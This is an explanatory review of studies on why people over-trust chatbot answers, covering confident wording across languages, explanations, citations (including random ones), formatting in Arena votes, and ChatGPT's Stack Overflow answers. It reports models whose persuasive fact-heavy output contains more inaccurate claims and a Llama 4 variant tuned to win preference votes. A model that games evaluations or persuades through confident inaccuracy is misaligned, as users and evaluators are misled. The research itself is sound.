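Languages differ in how often people hedge and what they mean by it. Japanese speakers commonly soften statements, while German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied whether these differences affect how much people rely on chatbots. They first gave three models the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to include an epistemic marker (a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty) in each answer. GPT-4o, the best of the three, produced its answers between September 2024 and February 2025.

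GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its strongly worded answers, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Its wording broadly followed the norms of each language. It used expressions of certainty in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones, and it hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers.

The researchers then had bilingual people play the trivia game in both English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it. People relied on plain statements even more than on answers with strengtheners. They were also more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. The same people played in both languages, so a difference between Japanese and English speakers cannot explain this.

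Rathi and colleagues suggest that a hedge means less in a language where hedges are routine. This is plausible, but the same people also relied more on answers with strengtheners in Japanese than in English, which the explanation does not predict. Perhaps they were more willing to rely on an answer in Japanese, whatever marker it contained.

To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiply the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong by the share of such answers that people rely on:

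overreliance risk = P(wrong | strong wording) × P(rely | strong wording)

For GPT-4o in English this gives 0.113 × 0.663 = 7.5%, and in Japanese 0.149 × 0.789 = 11.7%. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, and it combines error rates from exam questions with reliance on geography trivia. It also covers only strongly worded answers. In Japanese, at most 41% of answers were strongly worded, so at most 4.8% of all answers would be strongly worded, wrong and relied on. The figure for English is 3.1%. This makes the gap between the languages smaller, although hedged errors that people rely on would add to both totals.

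All of these models are old as of late 2026. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, so relying on a confident answer is more reasonable. The results on how people respond to wording should hold for longer, because the trivia players judged phrases rather than a model's knowledge. But people used to better models may now trust their answers more often, even hedged ones.

In a more recent study, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini word correct answers with different degrees of certainty in seven languages. Up to ten native speakers of each language then gave a lower and an upper bound for the model's apparent confidence in its answer. English speakers' ranges were about 23 percentage points wide on average, so even a single reader did not treat a phrase as an exact probability.

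Japanese readers gave the most certain phrases lower values than readers of any other language, and gave hedged phrases no higher values than English readers did. This is hard to reconcile with Rathi and colleagues' finding that people relied more on Japanese answers. But the two experiments measured different things, and a reader can judge that a model sounds unsure and still use its answer. The groups of readers were also very small, and the researchers excluded anyone who gave some very certain phrases a lower bound below 40%. They did this to catch careless readers, but it could also have removed people who distrust a model that sounds sure.

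### When hedging does not help or does not lower trust

Hedges make people less confident in an answer, as Steyvers and colleagues also found, but this does not necessarily improve their judgment. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging reduced people's confidence and their acceptance of AI answers without making people's judgments more accurate. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the results of Steyvers and colleagues, reports that uncertainty phrasing can help users gauge accuracy. It can do so when a model hedges more on answers that are likely to be wrong. If the model hedges at random, people can benefit only by checking the answer or relying on their own knowledge, both of which participants in the medical experiment were free to do.

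In some settings, moderate certainty earns more trust than high certainty. *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) found that jurors rated expert witnesses most credible when their confidence was moderate, and Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which medium uncertainty increased trust in a language model. But students in Price and Stone's experiments preferred the adviser who gave extreme probabilities. The results may differ partly because a witness who is sure of everything can seem arrogant, while a high probability on a stock tip seems informative.

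People might rate moderate wording as more trustworthy without relying on it more. In the trivia game with two agents, players relied on the confident agent's strengtheners 95% of the time and on its moderate phrases about half the time. Ratings can also stay the same when behaviour changes. In the medical experiment, hedges did not significantly change how trustworthy people said the system was, but first-person hedges made them agree with it less and want to use it less.

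Expressing uncertainty can even make people more willing to accept a model's answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens increased people's agreement with the AI. A few participants in the medical experiment thought the system hedged to seem thoughtful or to protect its credibility. Readers who take a hedge as a sign of care may trust the answer more, even though a model can easily add "I think" to a wrong answer too.

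## Length, explanations and citations

Chatbots usually add reasons and background to their answers, and often links to sources. Unlike a clear font or a phrase such as "I'm certain," these additions can be checked, and following the reasoning or opening a link might reveal that the answer is wrong. But they may also raise a reader's trust even if she does neither.

### Longer explanations

The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues that included the carts question varied the length of the models' explanations as well as their stated certainty. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. Of the 301 participants, 122 read the models' default explanations. The other 179 read explanations that combined three levels of stated certainty with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones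 had a median of 34. The shortest replies gave only the answer and how sure the model was, without reasons.

Participants were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer. According to the Bayes factors, the data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently than if they did not, and over 100 times more likely if short explanations had a different effect from no explanation.

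The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence of no real difference. Both AUCs are close to guessing, perhaps partly because the randomly assigned certainty was often misleading. People who read the default explanations did only slightly better.

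People may have responded to the additional reasons in longer explanations rather than to the length itself. Either way, the reasons were of little use to the readers, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at judging the answers.

### Matching stated certainty to model confidence

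The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to its chosen letter. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true." They then tested a rule that chooses the wording from this probability, p:

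- "I am not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "I am somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "I am sure" if p > θ₂

The thresholds θ₁ and θ₂ were 0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM 2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for GPT-4o. A p of 0.68 would therefore count as "somewhat sure" for GPT-3.5 and "sure" for GPT-4o.

The researchers simulated this rule's effect using ratings they had already collected, keeping only those where the randomly assigned wording happened to match the rule's choice. No participant used a chatbot that followed the rule. Lower ECE and higher AUC are better.

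| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording closed roughly a third to two thirds of the gap in AUC between readers and models. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. But that choice does not explain the whole improvement, since the average AUC for GPT-3.5 across all the thresholds they tried was 0.649, above the 0.589 for default explanations. The rule produced similar gains with another 81 people, who read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound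 more or less sure.

The simulation might also understate the benefit, because the certainty participants saw was unrelated to accuracy, so they couldn't learn to use it as a guide. Players in the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues did learn to do this when an agent's wording matched its accuracy, although they got feedback after every question.

Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose answers themselves. The rule improved their judgments of the model but did not make their own answers more accurate. Someone who rightly suspects that option B is wrong still has to know which of the other three is right.

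### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. They preregistered the experiment, fixing its design and analysis before collecting data. They asked 308 people in the United States eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but not search the internet themselves.

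| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

If Theta gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer was usually the more plausible one.

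Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5, but this difference was not statistically significant. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered it for wrong answers by 10, and this difference was significant. Even so, people were more confident in their final answers when Theta gave sources than when it gave a bare answer, whether Theta was right or wrong.

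Sources alone therefore protected people best against Theta's errors, but they would not be the best choice for every system. If a model is right a fraction p of the time and people behave as they did with Theta, the expected percentage of right final answers is:

Sources only: 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p)

Sources and explanation: 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.57. For a model that is right 95% of the time, adding an explanation to the sources would raise the share of right answers from 71% to 77%, although people would accept more of the model's errors. People might behave differently if they knew the model was that accurate.

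Most participants (189 of 308) opened no source links in any of the four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open links. In written comments, several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and one called their absence a "red flag."

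Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share only about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The researchers did not insert the contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for just three of the twelve questions, so something else about those questions may have made people more doubtful. Still, 70% agreement is high, given that the explanations on the screen contained enough information to refute the answers.

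### Citations that readers rarely check

Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) also tested irrelevant ones. The 303 participants each typed ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations, with links taken either from a web search on the answer or at random from those for other participants' questions.

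People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than valid ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. However, the test comparing zero, one and five citations treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them, so the result looks more certain than it is.

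The citations appeared as small numerals, and participants saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over one. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. For the other answers, valid and random citations looked identical, so the lower trust in random citations may come from people who checked. But 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, and finding a bad citation may have made them suspicious of later answers too. Chance differences between the groups could also explain the lower trust.

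Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, but it is just as likely that they checked answers they already doubted. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. A random citation seems to lose its benefit when someone checks it, but does not clearly make an answer less trusted than one without a citation.

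In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 people representative of US adults and showed them answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them with a friend, and the increase was the same whether the links were valid or were broken or made up. The effect was larger among people with less education. The experiment measured ratings and stated intentions, so it does not show how many people would have acted on an answer because of its links.

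People also seem to prefer answers with citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models with web search. They analysed them with the kind of regression used on Chatbot Arena to estimate how much style affects votes. Voters tended to prefer longer answers (coefficient 0.33) and answers with more citations (0.21). The preference for length was less than half as strong when people were looking up a fact.

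The researchers had a language model read the cited pages from about 800 conversations and judge whether they supported the claims. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters seem to have rewarded both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some of the "irrelevant" citations came close to supporting the claim, such as pages on a related topic or pages from which the model had drawn a slightly different conclusion, and a voter might reasonably have found these useful.

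The votes do not establish that citations caused the preference. An answer with more citations may draw on more research, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. Voters also chose the answer they preferred, not necessarily the one they trusted more, which may explain why more citations helped here while five did no better than one in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. *Trust Me on This* (2026) measured trust more directly by asking people which of two search-based answers they trusted, when one was objectively better. People did not always choose the better answer.

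### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations have helped people reject wrong answers in some experiments. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The table compares people who saw only the AI's answer with people who also saw an explanation by a language model or an expert.

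| | AI's answer only | Expert explanation | Language model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 62.5% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Recovered when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Final answer right | 48.5% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people did better than the AI alone when they saw its explanations and worse when they saw only its answers.

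The type of question probably matters. LSAT questions test reasoning about a passage, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text. They can't do that with a factual question, such as what share of the lungs is water, if they don't know the answer. But even on the LSAT questions, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

Research on chatbots that analyse data also suggests that explanations are more useful when they are easy to check. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), the chatbot's citations opened a floating window with the steps and results behind each claim. People who saw these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation. Incorrect claims also seemed less accurate with the citations than with the underlying program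 code, which contains the same kind of evidence but is harder for most people to read.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates maths and science problems that few of them could solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. An explanation arguing for the AI's answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong ones from about 53% to 58%. When the explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones.

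Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, while two-sided ones improve their judgment. Their study is too small to support so sharp a contrast, with only 25 people in each group judging eight answers each. People judged 54% of answers correctly with no explanation, 58% with a one-sided explanation and 60% with a two-sided one. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

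Explanations can also discourage people from looking at better evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people judged claims with the help of an AI fact-checker and could inspect the evidence behind its verdicts. They used the evidence less often when the system also explained its verdict in plain language, although they returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed. In Kim and colleagues' study, people also opened links less often when Theta gave an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

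### Why detail persuades

A detailed explanation resembles evidence, because someone who knows why an answer is right can usually give reasons. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found explanations compelling even when they had little content or when experts judged the content irrelevant. An explanation can also make a question feel settled. When Theta gave a wrong answer without explanation or sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation.

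Detail also takes time to check. In the tasks where Theta provided links, people who opened one spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a single yes-or-no style question with three relevant links, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who did not. A long answer may contain twenty separate claims, and a reader would have to look up each one.

An answer that makes more claims is also more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with three claims has an 86% chance of being free of errors, while one with twenty has only a 36% chance. The main conclusion may be right even if a detail is wrong, but readers are mistaken if a longer answer makes them more confident that everything in it is right.

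The largest study of factual detail, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. The models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues, and the study measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A prompt telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average. A basic prompt, which only told it to be as persuasive as possible, moved them by 8.3. Some psychological strategies, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic prompt.

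The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.76, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The researchers did not vary the number of claims separately, and a prompt that asks for facts may change which arguments a model makes as well as how many.

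The prompts that produced more claims often made them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers also estimated what would happen if they combined the most persuasive settings:

| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion change (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
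| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

In the most persuasive settings, a conversation would therefore contain about 6.6 inaccurate claims, up from 0.9, and about 15.5 accurate ones, up from 4.7.

The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from their inaccurate claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. This is consistent with people responding to true and false claims alike.

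Training two open-source models, one small and one large, to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate on average without significantly changing how persuasive they were. However, all these experiments measured political opinions rather than trust in the model, and one good argument can change someone's mind without convincing them that the chatbot is generally reliable.

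## Formatting and the weight of style in preference votes

Headings, bulleted lists and bold text change how an answer looks without adding a claim to it. Most of the evidence on how people respond to them comes from votes on sites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which began as a research project at UC Berkeley. Arena reports that its users have cast more than 82 million votes, which record which answers people preferred, not whether they believed them.

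### From votes to a ranking

Arena's battle mode reveals which models wrote the two answers only after the visitor has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking, so a well-known model's name cannot influence them.

Ranking models by their share of wins would flatter any model that had mostly met weak opponents. Arena's strength scores, β, avoid this problem. They come from the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths:

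P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.405 gives the stronger one a 60% chance. The strengths also predict results for pairs that voters have never compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A leads C by 0.81 and should win 69% of their battles.

The site estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable, which means maximising this sum over all votes:

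Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the predicted chance that the left-hand answer wins vote i, and yᵢ is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance.

### Adding style to the regression

In 2024 many people wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so far above Claude models that seemed better in use on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. In *Does style matter?* (2024), Li and colleagues at LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, examined whether style was the reason. They added response length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages to the regression used to rank the models.

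P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z_length + γ₂z_lists + γ₃z_headings + γ₄z_bold)

Each z is again a difference divided by a total, now normalised so that the weights, γ, are comparable. The table shows the 2024 weights and those LMArena published in 2025 after adding emojis and emotional tone.

| Feature | 2024, all four features | 2024, formatting without length | 2025, with emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
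| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.004 |

Length affects votes far more than formatting does. If the normalised features are in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of votes between equally strong models. At equal length, an advantage of one standard deviation in lists, headings and bold text together wins just under 52%. Lists seem much more important when the regression leaves out length, because long answers tend to contain more of them.

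Small weights can still reverse a ranking. Suppose a model called Lavish wins 55% of votes against a model called Terse, and its answers always exceed Terse's by one standard deviation on each of the four features.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lavish's lead in the votes | ln(0.55 / 0.45) | 0.201 |
| Part due to style | 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 | 0.323 |
| Lead in strength after adjustment | 0.201 − 0.323 | −0.122 |
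| Lavish's predicted wins at equal style | σ(−0.122) | 47% |

Adjusting for style moves Lavish from 35 points ahead to 21 points behind on the chess-like scale. The votes between these two models could not justify the adjustment by themselves, since Lavish's wins might come from its style or its ability. The style weights come from all the battles on the site, including many in which a model wrote more than its opponent on one prompt and less on another. Applying them to Lavish assumes that voters value its extra length as much as they value extra length from other models.

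Something similar happened on the real leaderboard. These are some of the overall ranks from August 2024:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini started ten places above Claude 3 Opus and ended one place below it. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Llama 3.1 405B kept the same overall rank and gained only one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially. Many models had nearly equal scores, so a modest change in score could move a model several places.

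Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs another arena inside its chat application, which occasionally asks users to compare their current model's next answer with one from a rival model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before adjustment, but controlling for length moved it to fourth and put GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 first.

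### Emojis and tone

The near-zero weight for emojis suggests that, on average, they do not win votes by themselves. Opposite effects could be cancelling out, since an emoji might please someone planning a party and annoy someone asking about a contract.

Tone had a somewhat larger effect. LMArena used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort chatbot replies into five tones. The weight was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. In a simple count of wins, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me."

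However, the labels do not separate tone from accuracy. In LMArena's example of a very negative reply, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot correctly answers that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. In the example of a negative reply, the chatbot gets a simple riddle about siblings wrong. A voter could dislike the first reply for correcting her and the second for its mistake, and the regression would count both votes as evidence about tone.

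### Current practice and AlpacaEval

Arena now publishes its leaderboards for text, image understanding, search and documents with and without style control. LMArena said in 2025 that it would soon extend sentiment control to every category, but Arena's dataset of its published leaderboards includes no sentiment-controlled version.

Arena has also changed the regression as it has learned more about its voters. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would default to the plain Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. This fits the finding by Miroyan and colleagues that voters cared less about length when looking up a fact. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats, and added corrections for two advantages in those battles, one for the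 answer on the left and one for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, uses a similar adjustment but replaces the human voter with a language model, which compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled version estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. Before entering the regression, the length difference goes through this formula:

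tanh(d / s)

Here d is the difference in length and s is the standard deviation of such differences. If s is 200 tokens, a 20-token difference gives a value of 0.10 whether the answers have 20 and 40 tokens or 500 and 520. Chatbot Arena's ratio, before normalising, gives 0.33 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second, which is probably closer to what a reader notices. The tanh function also levels off, so when one answer is 600 tokens longer than the other, adding another 400 barely changes the value.

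Length control makes AlpacaEval a better test of models, but it corrects for the length preference of the language model that judges the answers, not people's. Model judges also have problems that controlling for length does not fix. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

### Meta's Llama 4 entry

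In April 2025, Meta entered a model in LMArena that it had tuned to win votes. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download on 5 April, and its *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that this score put it ahead of GPT-4o and slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version people could download was a different model. *Llama 4*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, noted that many users had found it behaved very differently from the one in the arena.

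LMArena responded in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference," and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers." It published more than 2,000 of the battles so people could judge for themselves. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* quotes LMArena's acknowledgement that "style and model response tone was an important factor."

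LMArena also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025). Meta had disclosed the experimental version in its announcement, and heise online reported that the rules did not forbid customised models. But The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit." Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta eventually admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores.

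The fall to 32nd place is a poor measure of the effect of style, because the two versions were trained differently and may have differed in ability. The Decoder also points out that the gaps between neighbouring models were often tiny. LMArena's own regression provides better evidence. The experimental version's standing fell when the regression adjusted for formatting, emojis and tone, so at least part of its lead was associated with features that voters also tend to reward in other models.

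Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a developer that wants a score before release to confirm that the public model will be identical to the one tested. Arena removes the model if it differs. Developers may still test several variants privately and release whichever they like, and Arena then marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. These votes can correct the score of a variant that won by luck, but not of one that won because voters liked its style, since voters will keep liking it.

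### Why a style weight is not proof of bias

A positive weight for lists could mean that voters mistake tidy answers for good ones, or that lists are useful. Someone installing software, for example, has good reason to vote for numbered steps, because they are easier to follow than a paragraph. Style control removes both this benefit and any undeserved advantage from the model's score. The adjusted ranking therefore suits readers who want to compare the content of answers, while the unadjusted one may better predict which model people will enjoy using.

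Another worry is that better models may format their answers differently. The regression partly accounts for this, because each model's strength absorbs its average quality. The style weights then depend mainly on how votes change when the same models write longer or more structured answers on some prompts than on others.

But quality also varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose voters don't care about length, and two equally good models each refuse one prompt in ten with a single short sentence. The refusals lose, and because they are short, the regression gives length a positive weight. LMSYS notes that analysts could add words typical of refusals as another feature. That would reduce this error, but analysts would still have to think of every other way an answer can be both short and bad.

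Scale AI's arena results for o3 and o4-mini come closer to isolating the effect of formatting. Both models often answered without Markdown, the simple code that produces headings and bold text, and Scale AI showed the answers unaltered. Both tended to rank low, and controlling for Markdown raised o3 from ninth to fifth. However, a control that gives Markdown any positive weight would raise a model that uses little of it, so the rise is not separate evidence that o3 lost votes because of its plain text. Scale AI treats the missing formatting as a possible confounder that needs more analysis.

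### The missing experiment on formatting

It is hard to find experiments that change only an answer's headings, lists or bold text and then ask people how likely the answer is to be right. Such experiments would need to include some wrong answers to show whether formatting makes errors more believable. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown.

In a related experiment, Wu and Aji (*Style Over Substance*, 2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. These judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Grammar and length are not formatting, and a very short answer may leave out something the reader needs. Still, the result shows that an answer can win a comparison despite factual errors.

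Wu and Aji then had the judges rate separate qualities, including accuracy, instead of giving one overall verdict. This improved the language models' judgments, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgments. If the workers had noticed the errors but cared more about style, asking about accuracy separately should have helped. They may have missed the errors, in which case their votes are weak evidence of how much they care about accuracy.

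## Articulate but wrong answers to programming questions

Programmers can catch wrong answers more easily than most chatbot users because they can often run the code. In the best-known study of whether they do, *Who Answers It Better?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues at Purdue University compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They presented the final version in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

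### Grading ChatGPT's answers

The researchers drew 517 questions from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow, all with an answer that the asker had accepted. They balanced the sample by type (conceptual, how-to or debugging), number of views, and whether the questions were posted before or after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then gave each question's title, text and tags to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5, and kept its first answer.

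Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence. They refined their labels on small batches until they agreed well (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), then split the remaining answers, so only one person judged most of them. They graded four qualities:

| Quality | What the researchers looked for | Answers that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No errors, judged against the accepted answer, documentation and other sources | 52% |
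| Consistency | Same facts, concepts, code and number of solutions as the accepted answer | 78% |
| Comprehensiveness | Every part of the question and solution covered | 35% |
| Conciseness | Nothing redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary | 77% |

The 52% includes every answer with any incorrect information, from a minor slip to a useless solution. ChatGPT made errors in 58% of its answers to rarely viewed questions, for which it had probably seen less training data, and in 45% of its answers to popular ones.

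An answer that differs from the accepted one can still be right, since a programming problem often has several solutions. At least a quarter of ChatGPT's answers must have been both correct and different. *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2025) measured the reliability of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 by how closely their answers resembled accepted ones, so it could have underrated correct answers that took a different approach.

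Kabir and colleagues also compared the language of human and ChatGPT answers to another 2,000 questions. They used a program that counts words in psychological categories, and calculated the relative difference for each category:

RD = (ChatGPT's average − human average) / human average

ChatGPT's answers scored 13% higher than human answers on "clout," a measure of confident and influential language, and 21% higher on analytical language. Words for negative emotions were 34% less frequent. Words expressing certainty, such as "always," were no more common, but tentative words, such as "perhaps," were 10% less common. ChatGPT may therefore have sounded sure mainly because it expressed less doubt. This would fit the trivia games by Zhou and colleagues, in which players relied on plain statements about as often as on statements that included "I'm certain."

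### Choosing between two answers

Twelve people, eleven of them students, then compared answers to up to eight of the questions. ChatGPT was wrong on five of these and right on three. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer in random order, in similar formatting and without labels. They rated both, chose the one they preferred, and said which one was incorrect, if either. They could search the web but not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, which gave 56 pairs of ratings.

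Participants rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness on average, and ChatGPT's answers 3.21. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong.

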